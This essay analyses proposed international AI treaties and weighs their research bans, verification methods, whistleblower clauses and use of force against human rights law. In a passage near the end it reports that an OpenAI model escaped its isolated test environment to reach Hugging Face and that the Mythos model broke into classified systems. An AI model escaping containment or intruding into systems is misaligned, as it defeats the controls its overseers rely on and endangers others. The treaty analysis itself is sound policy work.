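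More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Trager, PauseAI, the Millennium Project and the Center for Existential Safety have also signed. People who propose safety-centred treaties have thus signed an appeal that offers a surveillance ban as an example. But the campaign endorses no particular example, so their signatures don't show that they would put such a ban in their own drafts.

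The organisers support the surveillance example by noting that all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a text containing it. This overstates the agreement, because the text is nonbinding and the United States was not a member when the others adopted it. Mass surveillance was also not among the six areas of agreement at the campaign's own workshops. Perhaps the participants thought existing law covered it, or perhaps it is harder to agree on than the UNESCO vote suggests.

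Some pressure has come from inside the industry. The organisers cite Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the American defence department. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to keep the same limits. Anthropic's contract shows that a supplier can write a surveillance ban into a contract, but such a ban covers only one company's models and lasts only as long as the contract terms.

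The organisers think a future treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. They suggest a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would check whether AI systems comply. Such a body could test a model's ability to copy itself by running it on an isolated computer. Testing the model would not reveal that a ministry was using it to decide who gets a passport, so inspectors would also need the ministry's records and probably testimony from people it had refused.

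### The Munich draft

The Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights takes human rights as its starting point. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich held a summit with the foundation Globethics on 16 July 2024, and more than 50 experts contributed to the draft. IEAI's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024) page lists "Prohibited use cases of AI" among the subjects the draft addresses. The institute intended the draft to start a debate rather than establish a binding framework, and hoped to take it to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025. The Policy Innovation Lab in South Africa describes it as a concrete proposal for a UN convention.

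Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), two of the people behind the draft, write in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* that a binding version should require states to ban any AI application that "inherently" conflicts with human rights law and the UN Charter. Such a treaty would qualify as an inclusion because it would create a duty to adopt use bans. That duty would be stronger than the Council of Europe's duty to assess whether a ban is needed.

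As examples of what states might have to prohibit, Kriebitz and Corrigan list AI that enables cybercrime and misinformation, incites ethnic or religious hatred, racialises people, or undermines their autonomy and dignity, as when someone uses it to make sexual images of a person without consent. They leave out social scoring and mass surveillance, although they mention earlier bans on both in their history of AI ethics. Indiscriminate surveillance would probably fall under the general duty anyway, since the Covenant forbids arbitrary interference with privacy.

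Social scoring is a harder case because of the word "inherently". A government could reply that its scheme rewards people for paying taxes and that only a badly run version would violate anybody's rights. Kriebitz and Corrigan want an independent special rapporteur to monitor and investigate harms from AI. The rapporteur could challenge that reply, but UN rapporteurs usually report and recommend, and cannot order a state to stop. A ban that named social scoring would leave the government less to argue about.

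In addition to its bans, the proposal would require states to ensure that people can opt out of AI systems, understand the decisions made about them and contest unjust ones. States would also have to hold multinational companies responsible for the effects of their AI abroad. If a foreign bank used a model to refuse a woman in Accra a loan, for example, she could demand an explanation and a remedy, even though that use of AI was not prohibited.

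Kriebitz and Corrigan propose no capability limit for the convention, either through a compute threshold or through a rule against building systems that may become too powerful. Their closest provisions concern the supply chain. They want states to protect data labellers, content moderators, and communities affected by the mining and water use that AI requires. They cite child labour in Congolese cobalt mines and protests in Chile and Uruguay over data centres that threatened local drinking water. Such rules could make a frontier training run more expensive or move it elsewhere. But they would apply equally to data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and a developer that complied could train a model of any size.

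The Munich convention would leave room for dangers that nobody has yet described. It is meant to be a "living document", with regular updates and general clauses on prohibited practices, partly because new research may make dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, more accessible. States could use those updates to add a capability limit, just as parties to the CIGI convention could add a surveillance protocol, and neither addition would require changing the other treaty. A state could join both the Munich convention and the CIGI safety protocol, and would then have to prohibit uses of AI that inherently violate human rights as well as systems that pose an unacceptable risk to the world.

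## Protection of people against the treaty's own enforcement

A treaty with no use bans can still affect people's rights through its enforcement. Limits on chips mainly affect the companies that own data centres. But MIRI's agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher, who drafted MIRI's agreement with three others, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. A state that wants to stop such research therefore has to monitor the people who might do it.

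### The research ban and its earlier version

Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and advances in designing and making AI chips. A Research Controls division inside the Technical Body classifies restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments must monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They must stop banned research and may not support it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

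Read literally, the paragraph on teaching and publishing binds only governments, so a professor could publish banned work as long as the government didn't help. But the drafters' notes show that they want each state to prevent these activities by anyone in its territory.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website is an earlier version of the same text, and its research ban is wider. Other changes between the two versions also affect individuals:

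| Subject | Version published with the book | MIRI's version of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models | Restricts improvements that "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut computation |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricts all research | Restricts research that would advance materially towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
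| Research for specific applications | No general exemption | Permitted if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment status and whereabouts | Employment status |
| Interviewers | An international agency | The United States and China |
| Details of declared training runs | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | The Technical Body shares them with the United States and China |
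| Council that rules on violations | 15 members, by majority | Initially the United States and China, by consensus |

Under the earlier version, a student's thesis on a rule-based program for planning bus timetables would count as restricted research, which her government would at least have to monitor. The later version doesn't cover her work. Dropping "whereabouts" also matters, because a state that tracks where a scientist goes will learn about her church and union meetings as well as her laboratory.

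The last three rows of the table show changes in the other direction. The November version lets scientists study more, but it gives two governments much of the information and authority that the earlier version gave to an international agency with a broader council.

### Interviews, auditors and penalties

Article IX requires each state to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the restricted topics and punishes those who break the rules. Penalties must be proportionate to the violation and strong enough to deter. The drafters cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. They also suggest in a footnote that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

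Under the article, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. They could also place permanent auditors inside organisations that seem likely to break the ban. A researcher's home state may oversee her interview to prevent misconduct, which protects her from foreign interrogators but not from her own government. The article doesn't mention a lawyer or a right to refuse to answer.

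The burden of monitoring depends on how many people count as working in related areas. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees. Monitoring the company staff would resemble vetting weapons scientists, while monitoring everyone who attends the conferences would cover much of an academic field.

Scher goes further than the agreement and lists 28 ways to verify research limits. Some are mild, such as having several employees sign a statement that their company is doing no banned research. Others include monitoring software on work computers, offices without personal phones, review of papers before publication, sting operations and polygraphs. Scher acknowledges that polygraphs have not been scientifically shown to be reliable for screening, but thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further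 investigation. An innocent researcher who does badly on a polygraph because she is nervous might then have her home searched.

Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each search warrant. Such a judge would be a substantial protection, but neither version of the treaty provides for one.

AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, and Scher notes that watching machines raises fewer legal objections than watching people. However, one of the listed methods would run automated checks on everything people ask AI models and everything the models answer. To give high confidence, the checks would have to cover virtually every relevant group of chips. A patient's questions to a chatbot about HIV medicine would then go through the same filter as a rogue laboratory's. Scher would design the checks to protect privacy, with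 human review only when needed, and many companies already screen for forbidden uses. But a government that controlled the filter could also set it to look for criticism of the president, and MIRI's agreement contains no ban on such uses.

### Whistleblowers

Article X has the most detailed rights safeguard in MIRI's agreement. It protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, or about another activity that seriously risks human extinction. States must prevent anyone from dismissing, blacklisting, threatening, prosecuting or imprisoning these people in retaliation. They can report anonymously, and even if they have signed a non-disclosure contract. States must also offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with safe travel. The article is meant to fix a weakness in nuclear inspections, where no treaty rule protects an informant whose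 own government retaliates.

The protection covers only people who report violations of the agreement. An engineer who reported a hidden data centre would qualify. An engineer who reported an inspector for taking patients' records away would probably qualify too, since Article IV forbids inspectors to remove data. An engineer who revealed that a ministry was scoring citizens' private messages would not qualify, because the scoring does not violate the agreement.

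Article X requires the Technical Body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. Another paragraph of the article weakens this protection by requiring the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese training run under her own name, the Technical Body would have to hide her name and also send her unfiltered report to Beijing. An American engineer would have the same problem with Washington. A lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities overrides the general rule on sharing, but the agreement has no court to decide the question. The version published with the book avoids the conflict because it does not require sharing everything with two governments.

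Mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty, and the Executive Council can respond with measures such as calling for sanctions. But only a state can raise the complaint. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and Wasil, has one sentence on whistleblowers, which requires states to establish "appropriate protections" for people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development to a government or a trusted international body. It does not require whistleblowers to act in good faith, so it might protect someone whom MIRI's clause would not. But it lets each state decide what protections to provide, and does not offer asylum, anonymity or any protection for families. A government could comply by banning employers from dismissing whistleblowers, and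 still prosecute the whistleblowers for revealing state secrets.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty also requires a state to report to the UN Security Council when it suspects an individual or group of developing highly dangerous AI. The treaty does not require the state to tell the suspects, hear their side or correct the report if it turns out to be wrong.

### Personal data and people at inspected sites

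Inspectors under MIRI's agreement could see a great deal of personal information. If a hospital group trained a diagnostic model with more than 10²² FLOP, Technical Body staff could examine the patient records it used. Article IV requires the government of the hospital's country to supervise this access, keep logs suited to the sensitivity of the data and protect the records against copying or unauthorised disclosure. The drafters' notes list health records, banking data and identifying details among the information they want to protect.

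These rules help prevent leaks, but they don't limit what inspectors may read. No clause requires the hospital to remove patients' names or tell patients about the inspection. Under Article IX, reports on researchers should keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible", which leaves the inspectors to decide what is possible.

The agreement also allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. These are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another state may watch the site and inspect anyone who leaves. The article sets no limits on a personal search, so foreign officials could search the bag and phone of a cleaner going home. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but the clause refers to the inspected state's information, not the cleaner's.

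### Civilians and the use of force

Article XII allows a state to use force against the development of superintelligence anywhere, including in countries that never joined the agreement. The state must have credible evidence, and its action must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

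Article XII requires states to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which puts the mission first. The laws of war are stricter, because they forbid an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission seems to require the attack. Article XII does not replace those laws, but it doesn't mention them. If a strike on a data centre cut off a hospital's electricity, the agreement would give the patients no compensation or way to complain.

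Researchers might be at risk as well. Article XII lists sabotage, seizure and attacks on hardware and facilities, but only as examples, and it also allows action over breaches of the research ban. The drafters cite Israel's air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, and Israel also killed Iranian nuclear scientists in that campaign. One sentence forbidding attacks on people because of their research would remove the doubt while still letting states destroy the chips.

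### A paper on cheaper training

Suppose Canada has joined MIRI's agreement, and a computer scientist at a Canadian university finds a way to train language models of the same quality with a third of the computation. She tests it on eight H100s with 10²¹ FLOP, which takes about 35 hours, and posts a paper online. Only the agreement's research ban affects her. Her experiments comply with its rules on chips and training, since she used half as many chips as she could keep undeclared and a tenth of the computation she would have to report.

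The Research Controls division would have to decide whether a threefold saving in compute is "dramatic". By the estimate the drafters use, that saving equals about one year of average algorithmic progress. It would bring a model like DeepSeek-V3 down from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the agreement's limit of 10²⁴. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced compute by a factor of about 7.2. Under the version published with the book, the division would have little to decide, because even a 2% saving would make the work restricted.

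If the division classed her method as controlled, Canada would have to monitor her work and open it to review, though it's unclear from Article VIII whether she could publish. If the division banned the method, Canada would have to stop her from publishing or teaching it and set a penalty for breaking the ban. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. Under Article IX, a researcher who makes a forbidden discovery by accident can report it through a secure system, but the article doesn't guarantee her immunity from punishment.

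Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also binds Canada, so any limit on her expression must pass tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. According to the Human Rights Committee's General comment No. 34, a law imposing such a limit must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion.

MIRI's clause is weak on legality. It defines neither "materially" nor "dramatically". In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change the boundary of restricted research immediately, and the change lasts 30 days before the Executive Council has to approve it. No article requires the division to publish what it has banned, and the division might prefer secrecy because a full list would show violators which methods were worth trying. Canada could fix much of this in its own law, for instance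 by banning only methods that cut training computation by more than half and punishing only people who had received notice.

Preventing mass death is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about necessity. The committee expects a state to identify the precise threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and what the person published. The best argument for a ban is that nobody can recall a method once it is online. Enough such papers could make home computers dangerous, and monitoring data centres would then no longer be enough. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. On this view, restricting thousands of researchers now could spare everyone else far more intrusive surveillance later.

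But a single paper is only one step towards that future, and the agreement's list of approved techniques is a milder measure that would already keep a declared laboratory from using her method in a large run. Banning the paper would add protection mainly against secret projects and runs too small to report. That benefit is real, but Canada would still have to explain why it could not get the same protection by, for example, letting her publish her results without the code and exact settings.

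Proportionality depends on the penalty and the length of the ban. A month's delay for review would be much easier to justify than a prison sentence. The division never has to reconsider old bans, so they could last indefinitely. A court that accepted MIRI's view of the danger could uphold a narrow, published ban on detailed instructions for achieving a very large saving. But the clause as written would probably fail on legality, however seriously the court took the danger.

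Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects conducting research as well as publishing it. States must respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research", and may limit it only by law, in ways compatible with the right, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The committee that monitors the Covenant accepts precautions against serious and irreversible harm, even when the science is uncertain. In its General comment No. 25 (2020), however, it places a strict burden of justification on states that restrict the content of research. MIRI's later version would be easier to defend because it does not restrict most applied research. The earlier restriction on every alternative to machine learning would cover much work that nobody considers dangerous.

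The researcher's rights would differ in the two countries that run the agreement. The United States has ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights but not the one that protects science, and China has done the reverse. American constitutional law would help her more than either covenant. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment protects academic AI research and that a scheme to classify it would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a ban imposed before publication. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the harm would be irreparable, but the government would struggle to show that one paper on efficient training posed a direct and immediate threat.

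### Whether an individual has any remedy

Under MIRI's agreement, the Canadian researcher could only ask the Research Controls division to clarify or change the boundary of banned research. The division is responsible for responding to requests for clarification, but it has no deadline and need not give reasons, and she would have no right to appeal its answer.

Only states can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. It would be useful to her if a foreign government had mistreated her and Canada took up her case, but in this example Canada is the state punishing her. Miotti and Wasil's treaty also provides only for disputes between states, although it has no research ban and would let her post the paper.

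Her other remedies are outside the agreement. She could challenge the penalty in a Canadian court and then complain to the Human Rights Committee, because Canada, unlike the United States and China, accepts complaints from individuals. Her complaint would be against Canada, and even if it succeeded, the committee could not order the Technical Body to lift the ban. National courts might not be able to either, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits.

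The UN Security Council used to freeze the assets of people it linked to Al-Qaida without giving them an independent body to appeal to. In 2009 it created an ombudsperson's office to examine their requests to be removed from the sanctions list. A treaty that bans research could create a similar office, with security-cleared staff who could see the secret reasons for a ban and decide whether it was justified.

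### The authoritarianism objection

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its plan could enable authoritarian rule, since governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. It argues that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement a private company, possibly in partnership with a government, would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, and others might never be able to remove them. The paper argues that a halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this.

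The drafters add that states already use many of the powers involved. The United States, for example, conducts extensive surveillance, including on its own people, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where governments need new powers, the drafters suggest multilateral control, narrow legal authority and transparency to guard against misuse.

A dictatorship with superintelligence would be far worse than an overbearing inspectorate, so the comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks doing nothing would protect liberty. It is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is many decades away, because the new powers would begin at once. It also compares the agreement only with having no agreement. The agreement could have kept every limit on chips and training while adding an appeal body, a right to a lawyer and public rules on what research is banned. These protections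 would do little to help anyone build superintelligence, so its danger is no reason to leave them out.

American surveillance is also a weak precedent for this purpose, because it shows that a government can watch people on a large scale but not that it can do so without violating their rights.

The agreement already contains some of the safeguards that the drafters suggest. The later research ban is narrower than the earlier one, and two rival governments share control. Their rivalry might stop either from abusing inspections in the other's territory, but neither has much reason to object when the other punishes its own scientists. The agreement requires a state to publish its reasons when it uses force, but it doesn't require anyone to publish how many researchers officials have interviewed or punished, or how many papers they have stopped.

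The drafters' reply does not address the position of other countries either. The Technical Body's methods may include a way for the Executive Council to switch off chips remotely if it can't verify that their owner is complying. Brazil, for example, would have no vote on whether to switch off chips that Brazilian hospitals used. The governments on the council would hold power over people who cannot vote them out, though much less power than a superintelligence might give its owner.

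At least one online critic of the book has complained of nearly the opposite, that a treaty is far too weak to stop superintelligence and that stopping it would take something closer to a world government. If that is right, effective enforcement would carry a greater risk of tyranny than MIRI's draft does.

Scher, at MIRI, also warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could misuse the verification methods for political repression, surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Scher thinks whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, but that some other methods would need extremely careful implementation. Scher leaves most of that work to future researchers.

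## The reasons given for leaving use bans out or putting them in

Most drafters never explain why their treaties ban no uses of AI, so a reader has to infer the reasons from arguments the drafters make for other purposes. Five reasons are consistent with what they have written. Only one of these, that use bans would keep major powers from joining, is argued in full by someone proposing an agreement.

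| Reason | Premises | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo extinction; humanity can survive the other harms; a treaty should deal only with harm that nobody can undo | MIRI's drafters rank the harms this way; the last premise is an inference |
| Participation | A treaty needs the major powers, above all the United States and China; use bans would drive some of them away | Bayer states the whole argument, and Trager and colleagues come close to it |
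| Verification | States must be able to check compliance; the drafts' tools count chips and computation; such tools don't reveal what a model is for | MIRI's drafters stress verification; applying the point to use bans is an inference |
| A halt is enough | Repression worsens as AI improves; a halt stops the improvement; separate bans are therefore unnecessary | MIRI's drafters argue that a halt would reduce misuse; the rest is an inference |
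| Existing law | Human rights law already applies to AI; another prohibition would add little | Legal scholars state the first premise; no drafter gives the argument as a reason |

### Extinction and the harms that humanity can survive

MIRI's drafters rank police-state oppression below extinction because humanity could probably recover from oppression. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European rights group AlgorithmWatch, criticises longtermism, which leads to similar rankings. The group defines longtermism as the idea that decisions should put effects on the far future ahead of present concerns, such as building a hospital.

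MIRI's ranking does not depend on the far future, so the criticism doesn't defeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites many experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and forecasts in which AI takes over AI research between 2028 and 2033. With eight billion people now alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths.

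The fact that extinction is worse than other harms is a weak reason to leave those harms out of a treaty. Doctors treat heart attacks before broken wrists, but they still treat the wrists. A ban on social scoring would make extinction more likely only if it made states less willing to join the treaty or distracted them from enforcing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty would halve a 10% risk of extinction, saving 400 million lives on average. If including a ban on social scoring lowered the treaty's chance of adoption by one percentage point, the ban would lead to four million more deaths on average. Few people would accept that many deaths to end social scoring. But if the ban raised the chance of adoption by one point, leaving it out would lead to the same number of deaths. The size of the risk makes a use ban's effect on adoption very important, but it doesn't show whether the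 ban would help or hurt.

International law doesn't reserve special treatment for irreversible harm either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the precautionary principle from environmental law to AI. Under this principle, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" should not wait for full scientific certainty before they act. The study uses it to support regulation against extinction, but the principle also covers serious damage that can be reversed, such as imprisoning people on the evidence of a faulty model when a court later frees them. The principle's status outside environmental law is disputed, so it gives both sides only modest support.

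### Keeping the United States and China

The claim that both the United States and China must join has good support. MIRI's drafters estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty also requires both countries to join.

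It is harder to show that use bans would drive states away. Bayer expects ideology to divide states over freedoms, but thinks they can compromise over an AI catastrophe because it seems distant. This reasoning fits Bayer's own proposal, which mainly asks states for transparency and cooperation, but it applies poorly to a halt in AI development. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty, Scher (2025) compared the AI industry with the market for the ozone-damaging chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol. That market was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's stock alone was worth $4 trillion. A government prepared to stop the most advanced AI work would already be making an enormous concession, and a ban on scoring looks small by comparison.

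Governments may not measure the concession in money, though. A ruling party that relies on surveillance to prevent protests might accept foreign inspectors in a data centre more readily than a rule against watching its opponents.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) bases the case for a treaty on national interest. No country, whether a dictatorship or a democracy, gains from a technology that could overpower its own security forces. A surveillance ban lacks this appeal because the government that accepts it may lose power while its citizens benefit. Miotti doesn't discuss use bans, but it is reasonable to infer that adding one would weaken the treaty's appeal.

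### What the two governments have accepted so far

The texts that the two governments have supported or resisted are some evidence of how they would react. China was among the UNESCO members that adopted the 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. In March 2024 it also co-sponsored an American resolution calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs.

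None of these texts is binding. They show that China is willing to endorse a document that rejects surveillance, but not that it would accept a rule that foreigners could enforce. China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, again urged China to review its security laws and investigate alleged violations in Xinjiang in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 (Türk 2026, *HRC63*).

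The United States proposed the 2024 resolution and signed the Council of Europe's convention the same year, but in September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that Türk won a second term in July 2026 despite opposition from the United States and Russia.

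The American defence department objected to Anthropic's limits on using its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the international law site Opinio Juris, their dispute over the weapons escalated in February 2026. A department unwilling to accept these limits from a supplier would probably resist them in a treaty.

But in its 2025 statement, the United States rejected international control of AI in general. An administration that held to that position would refuse MIRI's training limits even without a ban on social scoring. If it later accepted those limits because it had come to fear superintelligence, its views on surveillance might not change, and the use ban could then become the obstacle that Bayer expects.

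MIRI's staged plan includes a joint promise on critical infrastructure, which shows that its drafters don't expect every limit on use to frighten the two powers. But the promise only protects the two governments from each other, and doesn't limit what either can do to its own citizens.

The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Bayer's. The United States and China would probably both resist a binding, inspected ban on domestic surveillance. The record gives much less reason to think that China would reject a treaty over a sentence about human rights in the preamble, which Bayer would also leave out. Drafters could defer the question of a ban to the review conference held every three years under MIRI's agreement, although either country could veto an amendment.

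### Checking what a model is used for

Scher suggests judging a treaty by whether it prevents the feared harm, whether countries can verify it and how much it costs. Scher doesn't apply these tests to social scoring, but a ban on that use would be hard to verify. Limits on the connections between chips would stop large-scale training but still let existing models run, and inspectors would see little difference between a model that scores citizens and one that helps with homework.

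Inspectors could rerun part of a job to confirm that the operator had used the declared model, but to learn why the operator was using it, they would have to read the model's inputs. In a scoring programme, those inputs are citizens' private messages, so checking for surveillance this way would expose them to a second set of readers. MIRI's drafters also warn that controls on inference would need more invasive measures than controls on training.

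The best reply to the objection that counting chips cannot verify a use ban is that it cannot verify MIRI's own research ban either. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points and is not sure that interviews, whistleblowers and auditors would be enough. Investigators could use several of these methods to detect social scoring, often more easily, because a ministry that refuses passports has to tell the applicants, who can then complain, while a secret research group tries to leave no trace.

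Some proposals would also collect information about use. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which American cloud companies would record their customers' intended uses and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. This could expose a private contractor that scored tenants for a city, but it would not expose a security service that owned its own chips.

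A defender of MIRI's approach could argue that weak verification is worth accepting only when the danger is extreme. Hidden research might end in extinction, so a method that catches half of it is valuable. But if states repeatedly broke a surveillance ban without consequences, they might lose respect for the rest of the treaty. That risk is real, but it is a better reason to limit the ban to practices that victims can prove than to leave it out.

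The distinction between training and inference has also become harder to maintain. In August 2025 Scher said that a treaty could ban large training runs and leave inference alone because, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

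A treaty signed now would probably need to cover running finished models as well as training new ones. Its inspectors would then have to check how people use at least the most powerful systems. They would be looking for cyberattacks and forbidden AI research, and they would not see most face recognition and scoring, which would run on smaller models. Even so, a drafter could no longer justify leaving out use bans by saying that inspectors never look at what people do with AI.

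### Whether a halt already reduces repression

MIRI's drafters argue that people who don't fear a machine takeover may still support a halt, because it would also reduce risks such as unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI. They do not conclude that use bans are unnecessary. That conclusion would require showing that a halt reduces the surveillance governments carry out with models they already have.

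Much of that surveillance needs no further progress in AI, so a halt would leave repressive governments with the tools they have. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, has warned that AI tools for mass surveillance are already in use in Gaza and Iran. Türk described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression in several countries, including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. An analysis listed on Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* page argues that generative AI is helping repressive governments reach people abroad.

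It would also let them use more of those tools. MIRI's agreement limits how powerful a new model may be, but not how many copies of an old one a government may run in a declared data centre. A ministry that expanded from 2,000 chips to 20,000 could read roughly ten times as many messages with the same model. Companies that could no longer train larger models might rent out their spare chips for inference, which would make surveillance cheaper. Specialised research on face recognition could also continue.

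The argument is much stronger for future repression. Today's dictators depend on police officers, soldiers and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order or leak a document. A far more capable AI could do their jobs and would not have to be persuaded. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, mentioned the cynical possibility that somebody might want to build such a system in order to control it. A halt would prevent the creation of what may be the most dangerous tool of tyranny anyone could build.

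A halt can therefore keep repression from becoming much more powerful while doing almost nothing about existing repression. A use ban would address existing repression if governments obeyed it.

### Human rights law that already applies

No drafter justifies leaving out use bans by pointing to existing human rights law, although Trager and colleagues come closest when they leave privacy to national policy. Such an argument would rest on a sound legal premise, that human rights law already applies to AI. *Piercing the Veil* (Viveros Álvarez, 2026) starts from the position that international law is "technology neutral", so all of it applies to AI, including human rights law and the laws of war.

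However, Viveros Álvarez also argues that governing AI in separate compartments is untenable. Existing rules also provide the least coverage where a frontier treaty would matter most. China and the United States would run MIRI's agreement, but China is not a party to the Covenant, Americans cannot complain to its committee, and the EU's AI Act binds neither government.

New instruments have been slow to fill the gap. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* quotes the international lawyer Harold Koh, who sees a "league of autocrats" filling the space left by the United States' non-participation. When official work on rules for cyberspace stalled, Koh and other specialists wrote their own statements on how existing law applies, each signed by more than 100 leaders in the field. Koh's group plans to do the same for AI. Such statements cannot bind states, though they can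 help judges and diplomats. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports similar frustration with a summit that produced no binding human rights safeguards.

If existing law made use bans unnecessary, it would make a compute cap unnecessary too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* contends that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI that could cause extinction. Treaty drafters still want a cap because it is easier to determine whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP than whether a state has done enough to protect life. A ban that named social scoring would likewise be easier to apply than a general right to privacy.

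A defender of leaving the ban out of a frontier treaty could reply that a state that avoids the Covenant will not accept similar duties elsewhere. That may well be true of China, but the case for leaving the ban out then depends on the argument about participation and no longer on existing law.

### Permanent repression as a catastrophe

Three arguments support including use bans. Parts of each appear in proposals, speeches and campaigns, but no drafter of a frontier AI treaty has made any of them in full.

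| Reason | Premises | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent repression | AI could make a tyranny impossible to remove; that would be as irreversible as the harms treaties aim to prevent; surveillance is one of the means | Several proposals describe the danger; the case for a ban in a frontier treaty is an inference |
| Wider support | A treaty needs the backing of many states and of the public; many of them care most about present harms; they will not support a treaty that ignores those harms | Rights organisations state the concern about present harms; the last premise is an inference |
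| Limits in return for powers | A treaty gives governments new ways to watch people; governments can turn these to repression; they should accept limits on their own uses of AI in return | An inference from the safeguards that MIRI's drafters suggest |

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal for managing the arrival of human-level AI, counts "unprecedentedly durable authoritarian entrenchment" among the catastrophic risks, alongside loss of control. It attributes this risk to automated armies and bureaucracies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues and MIRI's drafters also warn of permanent tyranny. If a tyranny could never be removed, it would be an irreversible harm, and the distinction between survivable and irreversible harms would no longer justify leaving it out of a treaty.

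Supporters of a pure capability limit can reasonably answer that an army without human soldiers would need AI far more advanced than today's, which a limit on training would prevent. The usual use bans also cover many practices that have little to do with permanent tyranny. For example, an employer who uses a camera to detect bored staff violates their privacy but is unlikely to end democracy by doing so.

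The answer doesn't account for how long a halt might last. MIRI's drafters expect that it may take decades, and *A Narrow Path* proposes 20 years. A government that used existing models to find and imprison everyone who organised an opposition party could stay in power throughout. It might then face no organised opposition when the halt ended and it acquired stronger models. This is a reason to ban population-wide tracking and the scoring of political behaviour, but it gives little support to the other bans on the EU's list.

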